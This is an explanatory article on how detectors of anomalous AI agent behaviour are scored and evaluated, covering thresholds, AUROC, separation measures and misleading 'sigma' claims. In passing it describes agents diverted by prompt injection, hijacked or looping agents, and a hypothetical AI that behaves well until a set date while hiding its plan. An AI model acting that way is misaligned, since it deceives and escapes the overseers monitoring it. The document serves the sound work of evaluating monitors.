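# Statistical evidence standards for detectors of anomalous AI agent behaviour

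## How a detector of anomalous agent behaviour works

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. It might search a database, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to choose its next action. Agents can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. A web page may contain hidden instructions that divert an agent from its task, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent may also invent the arguments of a tool call or repeat one step endlessly without any attacker involved. A detector of anomalous behaviour is a separate program that looks for such problems. It gives each case it examines an anomaly score, which is higher for more suspicious behaviour, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

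Developers often summarise a detector's performance by the gap between its scores for normal and anomalous cases, sometimes measured in standard deviations ("5 sigma"). How informative this figure is depends on what the detector scored, which examples its developers labelled anomalous, and where they set the threshold.

### From a run to an alarm

A run, also called a trajectory, trace, rollout or session, is the full record of one attempt by an agent at one task. It contains messages (the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the model's replies), tool calls (the tool's name and the arguments the agent passed to it) and the results the tools returned. Many agents now reach their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol, and a gateway between the agent and its tools can log every call without access to the model's internals. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan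 and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses only such gateway logs, because a company often cannot obtain the prompts or internal reasoning of the agent it wants to monitor.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a cloud service in private preview as of September 2026, illustrates the whole detection process. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an inventory agent with a tool that lists stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has fetched the entire catalogue. There are no errors, and the agent breaks no explicit policy.

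The service first collects logs and traces, including the prompts and responses. From these it computes features that a program can compare across runs, in this case the volume and repetitiveness of calls. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical and lightweight machine-learning models make this first pass over all traffic and pick out the outliers. A language model then reads the full exchange of each outlier, and here it classifies the pattern as systematic scraping. A third layer can examine individual tool executions where needed. The service reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%. The customer's application can compare the severity and probability with thresholds the customer has set, and can block further tool calls or halt a later turn.

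Google Cloud defines the confidence score of a finding as the likelihood, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the session contains a true anomaly. By this definition, 95 of every 100 findings with a score of 0.95 should be real anomalies. People would have to check a large number of findings to establish whether this is true. Until they do, the score is useful for ranking sessions, but the 95% should not be taken as an established probability.

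Detectors also differ in when they act. Google's analysis happens outside the live path, so it does not slow the agent, but the agent may make several more calls before a finding appears. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that periodically checks a run in progress and, if it finds an anomaly at one step, halts the agent before the next.

A detector's performance depends heavily on the features it uses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained the same kind of classifier on two versions of the same sessions. One version held only metadata: tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response. The other held sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text in the arguments and responses. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.89 with embeddings. (AUROC is the probability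 that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one; random guessing gives 0.5.) Zavrak attributes the difference to attacks mostly changing the content that passes through the tools rather than the pattern of calls. However, the attacks in this dataset all targeted one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the higher figure may partly reflect that model's writing style.

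### The threshold and its four outcomes

Suppose a tester puts 100 normal runs and 20 anomalous ones through a detector whose scores go from 0 to 100, and plots how many runs received each score. The normal runs form a tall hump around 20, with a tail on the right that thins out past 50. The anomalous runs form a lower and wider hump around 60, with a few stragglers near 30. Between 30 and 50 the humps overlap. The threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and the detector raises an alarm for every run to the right of it. With the line at 40, the tester might count:

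| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 16 (detected) | 4 (missed) | 20 |
| Normal runs | 5 (false alarms) | 95 (correctly passed) | 100 |

The false alarm rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of normal runs that raise an alarm, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. The detection rate, which papers call the true positive rate or recall, is the share of anomalous runs that raise an alarm, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by anomalous runs, here 16 out of 21, or 76%. The first two rates each use a single row of the table, but precision uses both, so it falls when anomalies become rarer, even if the detector has not changed.

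Many papers also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Here it is 0.78. The calculation leaves out the 95 normal runs that the detector did not flag.

Moving the threshold to 30 might catch 19 of the 20 anomalous runs but raise 15 false alarms, and precision would drop to 19 out of 34, or 56%. As long as the score distributions for normal and anomalous runs overlap, no threshold eliminates both missed anomalies and false alarms. A better detector moves the distributions further apart. AUROC and the separation (the distance between the two mean scores, in standard deviations) are meant to measure that gap without choosing a threshold.

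A detector with two passes, such as Google's, has a detection rate for each. Suppose the first pass flags 90% of anomalous runs and 10% of normal ones, and the second confirms 90% of the flagged anomalous runs and 10% of the flagged normal ones. Together they detect 81% of anomalies (0.9 × 0.9), and the second pass cuts the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But the language model only checks runs that the statistical first pass has flagged, so the whole system can't detect more anomalies than the first pass does.

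### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors use statistics of tool use. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explained the general idea in a 2023 interview with Filan, using the example of a widget factory. Nobody knows exactly what a bad widget looks like, but the average widget is good, so the factory measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Such a detector learns only from normal runs, or from traffic that is nearly all normal. It works well for anomalies of quantity, such as loops and runaway token use, but it can fail badly when the anomaly is in the meaning of a step. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) averaged the embeddings of all steps in a run, which hides one bad step among several good ones, and gave the averages to three standard outlier detectors. Their F1 scores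 were between 0.53 and 0.69.

TraceAegis also learns from the tool-call records of normal runs only, but it extracts rules instead of averages. It infers from past runs which tools follow which and then, with the help of a language model, the conditions under which each sequence is appropriate. It flags any new run that breaks either kind of rule. It labels each run normal or abnormal without giving a score, so there is no threshold to adjust and nobody can calculate a separation figure for it.

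Other detectors are models trained on sequences of actions. Advani's system, Trajectory Guard, learned from 5,752 normal runs. One part compresses a run into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the original steps from them, and the reconstruction is poor when the steps follow an unfamiliar order. Another part measures how well the steps fit the user's task. Training used no anomalies, but Advani needed them to choose the alarm threshold, which was the value that gave the highest F1 on a set in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into good runs. On new runs with the same kind of insertions, the system reached an F1 of 0.92. It also detected 86% and 92% of the anomalies in two outside collections. Those collections contained no normal runs, so the false alarm rate could not be measured on them, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100% on both.

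A developer who has labelled anomalies can train a classifier on both normal and anomalous runs. Zavrak did this and got the best results, an AUROC of 0.975, from ensembles of decision trees that used pooled embeddings and ignored the order of the calls. Advani's outlier detectors had failed with rather similar features. The datasets and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the labels probably account for much of the difference in performance. Such a classifier learns the attacks in its training data, so good results on those attacks are only weak evidence that it would detect a new type.

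A language model can also read the record directly and judge whether it is anomalous. An off-the-shelf model needs instructions but no runs to train on. In Advani's comparison, Gemini Flash 1.5, now an old model, had an F1 of 0.95 on the inserted anomalies, better than Trajectory Guard's 0.92, but it took about 600 milliseconds per run against 32. This delay is the reason for a faster first pass like Google's. Developers can also train a language model for the job. *TrajAD* did so with normal runs and altered copies of them, which serve as labelled anomalies, after finding that general-purpose models had difficulty telling the two apart. The two papers report different results for models without this training, and the difficulty of their anomalies may well be the reason. A step about tower maintenance in the middle of a customer's phone upgrade, for example, is easy to spot.

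A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that takes as input the activations of the agent's language model, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers usually train a probe on labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs, though they can also model the activations of normal runs alone and flag any that lie far from these. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not normally have. Zavrak notes the same restriction for MindGuard, a related detector of poisoned tools that uses a model's attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each piece of text influences the next).

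### What "anomalous" means

All of these methods compare a run with some description of normal behaviour, so they flag unusual runs, whether or not those runs are harmful. Google's inventory agent behaved unusually, but the same tool calls could come from a competitor copying the catalogue or a new warehouse manager doing a stock-take. The tester has to decide which runs count as anomalous. An alarm on the inventory run counts as a detection if the tester labels the run anomalous, and as a false alarm if the tester labels it normal.

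Harmful behaviour can also look routine, and Liu and colleagues designed half of their abnormal runs to look this way. One of their agents directs patients to hospital departments by extracting the symptoms, analysing them, and calling the tool of the appropriate department. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department uses the right tools in a familiar order, and only the combination of symptom and department is wrong. The language model DeepSeek-V3, reading the records by itself, caught 113 of 150 such runs. TraceAegis, using the same model to apply its rules, caught 148. The gain is large, but this agent follows a fixed workflow. An agent that writes software or does research seldom repeats itself as closely, so rules would be much harder to extract from its past runs.

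Xu's research, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for unusual reasoning inside a model in the hope of catching bad behaviour that no outside measurement reveals. Filan asked what would count as anomalous in an AI that checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50, since on day 50 it is still carrying out the same plan. Xu answered that the date check had given one result throughout training and now gives another, and that a detector could flag any such change. He conceded that a model that had only seen dates before 2024 would set off the same alarm on 1 January 2024, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the disguised plan will also flag many harmless changes.

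Many organisations have trouble with an earlier step, defining normal behaviour. IT Brew reported a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, in which 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline of normal agent behaviour. The survey came from Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software and has an interest in the problem looking large. The results are also a little odd, since 87% of security teams claimed that behavioural baselining (for users and systems generally) was mostly or comprehensively in operation. Patricia Titus, the company's field chief information security officer, attributed the difficulty to many firms lacking a good list of the agents they run or a named person responsible for each.

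## Ways to measure the gap between normal and anomalous runs

Some measures describe how far a single run lies from normal behaviour, and others compare two groups of runs. Developers report both in standard deviations (SDs), so a reader needs to know which kind of measure a figure comes from before interpreting it.

### One run against the normal runs

The z-score of a run is its distance from the average normal run, in SDs of the normal runs:

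z = (x − m) / s

A run's z-score on a feature is (x − m) / s, where x is the run's value and m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation (SD) over a collection of normal runs. If an agent's normal runs average 12 tool calls with an SD of 4, a run with 30 calls has a z-score of (30 − 12) / 4 = 4.5. This run is very unusual, but one high z-score is no evidence about how many other anomalies the detector would catch.

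Most detectors use several features, and these are often correlated. Runs with more tool calls, for example, usually consume more tokens. The Mahalanobis distance combines the features into one number and allows for these correlations. For two features with z-scores a and b, and a correlation of r among normal runs, the distance D is given by

D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

Suppose calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.9. A run that is 2 SDs above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of only 2.1, because runs with many calls normally use many tokens. A run that is 2 SDs above average on calls and 2 SDs below on tokens has z-scores of the same size, but its distance is 8.9 because hardly any normal run combines many calls with so few tokens.

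For any number of features, the formula is D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m), where x and m are now lists of feature values and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, explain that multiplying by the inverse of the matrix's square root stretches and rotates the data until every feature has an SD of 1 and no two are correlated. D is then an ordinary straight-line distance.

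A Mahalanobis distance of 3 is much less unusual than a z-score of 3, since every added feature is another way for a normal run to differ from the average. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), about 0.3% of normal runs lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean on a single feature. With two features, 1.1% of normal runs have a distance above 3, and with ten features 53% do. The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate, since for 128 features it contains 8,256 different variances and covariances.

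### The separation between two groups

The separation, d, compares the average scores of the two groups:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ is the mean score of anomalous runs, m₀ is the mean score of normal runs, and s is an SD of individual scores. For now, suppose both groups have the same SD. If anomalous runs average 60, normal runs average 20 and each group has an SD of 16, then d is 2.5.

This measure comes from signal detection theory, where it is called d′ ("d-prime"). Psychologists use the theory to study how observers decide whether a faint signal is present in noise. An observer who often answers "yes" may have good hearing or may just be quick to say yes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that the theory treats these separately, where d′ is the standardised distance between the noise and signal distributions and the criterion is the point at which the observer starts to answer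 "yes". For an anomaly detector, the criterion is the alarm threshold. Moving it changes both the false alarm rate and the detection rate but leaves d the same.

Significance tests also express the gap in sigmas, but they divide it by the uncertainty in the means, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, so their figures are not comparable with d.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. The example with 100 normal and 20 anomalous runs gave two points on the curve: 5% false alarms and 80% detection at a threshold of 40, and 15% and 95% at a threshold of 30. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces the curve from the bottom left, where no run raises an alarm, to the top right, where every run does. The curve for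 a detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal, and the curve for a good detector rises steeply near the left edge.

AUROC is the area under this curve. *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* (Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues, 2025) shows why this area equals the probability used earlier to define AUROC, that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The two are equal because each is the share of anomalous runs that score higher than a given normal run, averaged over all normal runs. With 20 anomalous and 100 normal runs there are 2,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 means that the anomalous run scored higher in 1,900 of them, counting each tie as half.

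AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing each score with its logarithm leaves the ROC curve unchanged but can change d greatly. Suppose three normal runs score 1, 10 and 100, and three anomalous runs score 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. AUROC is 1 on either scale. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both groups have an SD of 1, and d is 3. On the original scale, the gap between the means is 675 times the SD of the normal runs but less than one SD of the anomalous runs.

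### Converting one measure into another

If both groups of scores are Gaussian with the same SD, d determines the entire ROC curve. If the scores are shifted and rescaled so that normal runs have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, anomalous runs have a mean of d and an SD of 1. Φ(x) is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below a point x SDs above its mean; for example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2.33) is 0.99.

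Place the threshold z SDs above the normal mean. The false alarm rate is the share of normal runs beyond it, 1 − Φ(z). An anomalous run raises an alarm if it scores above z. The threshold is z − d SDs from the anomalous mean, so the share of anomalous runs above it is 1 − Φ(z − d). The Gaussian curve is symmetrical, so this is the same as

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

For AUROC, draw one anomalous and one normal run at random and subtract the normal score from the anomalous one. The difference has a mean of d. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, since the variances of independent quantities add, so its SD is √2. The anomalous run scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

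AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) uses the same result in a quite different field, the statistics of police searches. The formulas give these values:

| Separation d | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
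| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 97% |

At d = 2 the AUROC is 0.92, but at a 1% false alarm rate the detector misses nearly two thirds of anomalies. Going from d = 3 to d = 4 adds only 0.015 to the AUROC but cuts the share of anomalies missed at that false alarm rate from 25% to 5%.

A tester can also use the formula to estimate d from a false alarm rate and its matching detection rate, by looking up the z value for each. At the threshold of 40 above, a false alarm rate of 5% corresponds to z = 1.64, and a detection rate of 80% means that d − z is 0.84. Adding the two gives a d of about 2.5.

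Real agent detectors sometimes fit these formulas closely. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent runs, some of them hijacked by prompt injection. One detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, had an AUROC of 0.936. The equal-spread formulas predict that it should detect 68% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 4.5%, which matches the measured value. For a simpler classifier with an AUROC of 0.879, they predict 78% detection at a false alarm rate of 19%, and the measured value was 77%. The fit was poorer for AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model judges each action (71% predicted, 77% measured). None of these comparisons used a false alarm rate as low as 1%, where the result depends on the extreme tails of the score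 distributions and the Gaussian assumption is harder to trust.

### When the two groups have different spreads

Anomalous runs often vary more in score than normal ones. A runaway loop may get an enormous score, while a single wrong argument may barely raise the score at all. Suppose both groups' scores are still Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 for normal runs, and a mean of 5 and an SD of 3 for anomalous runs.

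The size of the gap depends on which SD it is divided by. If normal runs have an SD of 1, anomalous runs have an SD of 3, and their means differ by 5, the gap is "5 sigma" in SDs of the normal runs. Dividing by the usual pooled SD, the square root of the average of the two variances, √((1 + 9) / 2) = 2.24, gives 2.2. Dividing by the plain average of the two SDs, which is 2, gives 2.5. Das and Geisler define an index based on how much the two distributions overlap. It is the separation, in SDs, between two equally wide Gaussians with the same overlap, which is 2.7 in this example. They recommend it as the most accurate description of how well an ideal observer could tell the groups apart, and show that the index based on the pooled SD can understate this by almost 30% when the spreads are very unequal.

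"Pooled" is also ambiguous, because many statistics packages weight each variance by the number of cases. In a test with 100 normal and 20 anomalous runs, this weighting gives a pooled SD of about 1.5 and a gap of 3.3. Adding more normal runs would increase the gap further, even if the detector stayed the same.

A 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 normal SDs above the normal mean, at a score of 2.33. The anomalous mean is 5 and the anomalous SD is 3, so the threshold is (5 − 2.33) / 3 = 0.89 anomalous SDs below the anomalous mean. The real detection rate is therefore Φ(0.89), or 81%. A reader who looked up "5 sigma" in the last row of the table would expect 99.6%, which is too high. Using the pooled figure of 2.2 in the table's formula gives 46%, which is too low.

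The AUROC is 0.94. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal one has a mean of 5 and an SD of √(1 + 9) = 3.16, and Φ(5 / 3.16) is 0.94. The pooled figure gives exactly the same answer, since Das and Geisler's formula for it is √2 times the z value of the AUROC. So a pooled d is a reliable guide to AUROC for Gaussian scores, but it can be a very poor guide to detection at a particular threshold. Three detectors with the same gap of 5 illustrate this:

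| SD of normal runs | SD of anomalous runs | Gap in normal SDs | Gap in pooled SDs | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.94 | 81% |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.94 | 46% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.94 | 2% |

In the last row, the normal runs' scores vary more than the anomalous runs' scores. Keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 6.98, and almost no anomalous run scores that high.

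A common check on the Gaussian assumption would not reveal the problem. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) converts its d′ to an AUROC with the equal-spread formula and reports the result beside the AUROC measured directly from the scores. This is good practice because a large difference shows that the scores don't have the assumed shape. But if d uses the pooled SD, the two values would agree for all three detectors in the table. A better test for unequal spread is to plot the ROC curve with both rates converted to z values. Gaussian scores give a straight line whose slope is the normal SD divided by the anomalous SD (1/3 for the first detector, 1 for the second and 3 for the third).

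A claim of "5 sigma" means little unless the developer states which standard deviation (SD) the gap was divided by. Giving the SDs of both groups, or the detection rate at the intended false alarm rate, is better still.

### What AUROC and F1 can hide

The three detectors have the same AUROC, which is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The ROC curves of the first two cross at a false alarm rate of about 20%. The first detector catches more anomalies below that rate and the second catches more above it, and these differences cancel in the average. But few people would run a detector that flags a fifth of all normal runs, so the second detector's advantage would rarely matter in practice.

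False alarm rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught no anomalies at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99 if it caught all of them at higher rates. Less extreme cases are common. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, treats AUROC as secondary because a detector can have a respectable AUROC and detect almost nothing at a 1% false alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an AI agent monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of anomalies at a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate within 5%.

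One alternative is the partial AUROC, the area under only the useful part of the curve, such as false alarm rates from 0 to 5%. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average detection rate within it. For two equally wide Gaussians with d = 2, this average is 0.48, compared with a full AUROC of 0.92. Changing the range can reverse the ranking of two detectors whose curves cross. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) avoids a sharp cut-off by weighting the curve. The weight is greatest at zero false alarms, halves by 5% and halves again by 10%.

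The simplest alternative is the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, which *ARB* puts first in its results. It describes one way the detector might be used, and it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It does require enough normal runs to estimate the threshold accurately, and someone has to decide in advance what false alarm rate is tolerable. Agent researchers rarely report it. Abbasi and colleagues listed the metrics used in eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Only four evaluations included any measure that covers a range of thresholds, and only one, of Meta's LlamaFirewall, included a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, which it measured on prompts rather than runs.

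AUROC does have a major advantage over F1: it stays the same when the proportion of anomalous runs in the test changes. This is a good reason to use it for comparing detectors across test sets, and *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for it on grounds of consistency. F1 has no such stability. If p is the share of test runs that are anomalous, T the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

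F1 = 2pT / (pT + p + (1 − p)F)

In the earlier example, 20 of the 120 runs are anomalous, and the detector's F1 is 0.78 at a threshold of 40 and 0.70 at a threshold of 30, so 40 looks better. If half the runs were anomalous and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, F1 would be 0.86 at 40 and 0.90 at 30, so 30 would look better. The same reversal can happen between two detectors, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, and a developer could exploit it by choosing a mix of normal and anomalous runs that favours their own detector. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows that F1 can also make a hard dataset look easier than an easy one if the hard one contains a larger share of anomalies.

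In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation. A useless detector that flags every run would have an F1 of 0.28 at the lower end of this range and 0.93 at the upper end. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the F1 that flagging every run would achieve on the same data.

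### Combining the steps of a run

All these measures start from one score per run, but a run has many steps, and how a detector combines their scores can determine whether normal and anomalous runs separate at all. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each with its own score. Scores for normal steps are independent and Gaussian with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. In an anomalous run, one step's score has a mean of 5, so that step alone has a separation of 5.

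Suppose a normal run has 20 steps with independent scores, each normally distributed with mean 0 and SD 1, and an anomaly raises one step's score by 5. If the detector averages the scores, the anomaly raises the average by 5/20 = 0.25. The SD of the average is 1/√20 = 0.22, so this is a shift of only 1.1 SDs, and the detector catches 11% of anomalous runs at a 1% false alarm rate. If the detector uses the highest score instead, keeping the same false alarm rate requires a threshold of 3.29, because any of the 20 steps in a normal run might score high by chance, but it still catches 96% of anomalous runs. Averaging works better when the anomaly raises every step's score slightly. If each score rises by 0.5, averaging catches 46% of anomalous runs, while using the highest score catches only 5%.

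Trajectory Guard (January 2026), described earlier, went through three designs that combined steps differently. Advani drew the runs from two public collections. Galileo contains plans for business tasks in areas such as banking and telecoms, written as plain-language commands, and AgentAlign contains structured tool calls. The test set had 1,000 normal runs (250 from Galileo and 750 from AgentAlign) and 836 runs with wrong steps inserted.

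The first design averaged the step embeddings, which ignores their order. The second also ignored order, but it trained the embeddings so that a run would lie close to its own task and far from other tasks. The third and final design kept the match to the task and also reconstructed the sequence with a recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in order. The false alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

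| Design | Precision | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged steps, isolation forest | 0.43 | 70% | 78% | 0.53 |
| Averaged steps, one-class SVM | 0.45 | 71% | 73% | 0.55 |
| Averaged steps, variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 57% | 8% | 0.69 |
| Match between task and run | not given | not given | not given | about 0.82 |
| Sequence model with task match | 0.94 | 91% | 5% | 0.92 |

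Flagging every run in this test would give an F1 of 0.63. Two standard outlier detectors, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM, scored lower. Both flagged normal runs at least as often as anomalous ones, and their separation was roughly zero. The equal-spread formula gives a d of about 1.6 for the variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and rebuilds its input) and about 3 for the final system.

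Advani blames the first design's failure on averaging, which probably contributed. But the autoencoder also used averages and still found a fair amount of signal, so the choice of outlier detector mattered too. There is also reason for caution about the second design's figure. In a later comparison on a balanced validation set, training for the task match alone gave 0.82, for reconstruction alone 0.75, and for both 0.92. Advani also used that set for tuning, so all three values may be somewhat optimistic.

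The final system did worse on long runs, with an F1 of 0.87 for runs of 11 or more steps, compared with 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5. Long normal runs are harder to rebuild from the network's 128 numbers, which raises their anomaly scores and causes false alarms. If the scores for normal and anomalous runs were Gaussian with equal spread, a d of 3 would mean about 75% detection at a 1% false alarm rate, well below the reported 91%. Advani gives neither an AUROC nor the distribution of scores, so readers can't check this.

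## Three different quantities called sigma

A developer who reports a "5 sigma" result could mean that one run scored 5 SDs above the average normal run, that the average scores of anomalous and normal runs lie 5 SDs apart, or that the difference between those averages is 5 standard errors from zero. The SDs in the first two meanings describe the spread of individual scores, whereas a standard error is the SD of an estimate, such as a mean.

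The same test can give very different values for the three sigmas. In the earlier example, the 100 normal runs score 20 on average and the 20 anomalous runs score 60, with an SD of 16 in both groups. Suppose the most suspicious run scores 100.

| What the developer measures | Calculation | Result | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of one run from the normal mean, in SDs | (100 − 20) / 16 | 5 | How unusual that run is |
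| Distance between the two means, in SDs | (60 − 20) / 16 | 2.5 | How well scores separate the groups |
| Distance between the two means, in standard errors | (60 − 20) / 3.9 | 10.2 | Whether the groups differ at all |

Only the separation, 2.5, can be used to estimate what share of anomalies the detector would catch. If the scores are Gaussian, that share is about 57% at a 1% false alarm rate. A reader who mistook the 5 or the 10.2 for the separation would expect the detector to catch nearly all of them.

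The single-run figure also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If normal scores are exactly Gaussian, one normal run in 3.5 million scores 5 SDs or more above the mean, but few people have checked the shape of a distribution that far out. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, notes that statisticians doubt the physicists' criterion because real data rarely follow a textbook distribution so far into its tails. Without an assumption about the shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 1 normal run in 26 scores that high. For a service that handles 10,000 runs a day, the Gaussian figure means about one false alarm a year, while Cantelli's inequality allows up to 385 a day.

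### How more data raises the figure

The standard error of a mean is the SD of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. For the difference between the means of n₀ normal and n₁ anomalous runs, all independent and with the same SD, s, it is

standard error = s √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

In the example, this is 16 × √(1/100 + 1/20) = 3.9. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard error gives the number of standard errors, t. When both groups contain n runs, the formula simplifies to

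t = d √(n / 2)

The separation d depends on the detector and the runs it is applied to, so more testing only makes the estimate of d more accurate. But t grows with the square root of n, so a developer can double t by collecting four times as many runs.

With a d of 0.2 and 1,250 runs in each group, t is 0.2 × √625 = 5. The AUROC is about 0.56, and at a 1% false alarm rate the detector would catch 1.7% of anomalies, compared with 1% if it raised alarms at random. Each row of the next table describes a result exactly 5 standard errors from zero, assuming Gaussian scores with equal spread in both groups.

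| Runs in each group | Separation d | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1,250 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |

A reader who knows t and the size of each group can recover the separation by multiplying t by √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). The reader cannot do this if a developer reports only "5 sigma" without the number of runs.

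People in other fields often confuse standard errors with SDs. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that readers may think the standard error shows how much individual values vary, and notes that pharmacology journals are full of graphs that show the standard error. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* found that 19.3% of a sample of sports-medicine trials used the standard error to describe how much participants varied. If someone took a standard error from a report on a detector and used it as the SD in the formula for d, they would inflate d by a factor of the square root of the sample size. With 100 runs in each group, a d of 0.5 would become 5.

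### A significant result that could not classify

In 2014 the psychologists ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney published a study that seemed to show that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of two suspects under interrogation, one lying and one telling the truth. Asked directly who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. The participants then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into the categories of truth and lie. Before each word, a photograph of one suspect appeared too briefly to be seen consciously. Participants sorted the words slightly faster when the photograph matched the word, for example when "deceitful" followed the liar's face. The experimenters concluded that the participants had judged the suspects accurately without knowing it, and newspapers passed on the advice to trust one's instincts.

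Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, reanalysed the experimenters' public data. Participants responded 4.4 milliseconds faster on average in matching trials, with a standard error of 2.0 milliseconds. The difference was therefore 2.2 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.03. If matching had no effect, about 3% of such experiments would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. But each participant's reaction times also varied from trial to trial, with an average SD of 146.5 milliseconds. The separation was therefore 4.4 / 146.5, or 0.03 SDs.

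If the participants had unconsciously recognised the liar, their reaction times should reveal whether a given trial was a matching one. Franz and von Luxburg tried to classify the trials in two ways:

- They split each participant's trials at the median reaction time and labelled the faster half as matching. This is the best possible rule if the times in both conditions follow normal distributions with equal spread, or lognormal ones. It was right 50.6% of the time.
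- They made no assumption about the distributions. For each participant, they found the threshold that worked best on a random half of the trials and tested it on the other half, and they averaged the results of ten such splits. This method was right 49.3% of the time.

They also used the correct answers to choose the most accurate threshold for each participant on these trials. Even then, accuracy was only 53.7%. The original study had treated 54% as a sign that people are incompetent at detecting lies.

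These results match what the separation predicts. For two Gaussian groups of equal size and spread, the best threshold lies halfway between the means, d/2 standard deviations from each, and classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of cases correctly. When d is 0.03, that fraction is 50.6%.

The difference was significant because the test compared averages over many trials. Each of the 66 participants did about 180 trials of each kind, for a total of about 11,880 of each kind. Franz and von Luxburg estimate the standard error of the difference as 146.5 × √2 / √11,880 = 1.9 milliseconds, close to the 2.0 they measured. Averaging removed nearly all the variation between trials. A classifier has to judge one trial at a time, so its judgments are subject to the full 146.5 milliseconds of variation however many trials the experimenters collect. With about 55,000 trials of each kind, the same 4.4-millisecond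 difference would have been 5 standard errors from zero, but the median rule would still have been right 50.6% of the time.

The original study reported an effect size, a d of 0.27, which looks like a separation and is nine times as large as 0.03. The experimenters calculated an average effect for each of the 66 participants, then divided the mean of these averages by their SD. The 0.27 is therefore measured in SDs of participants' averages.

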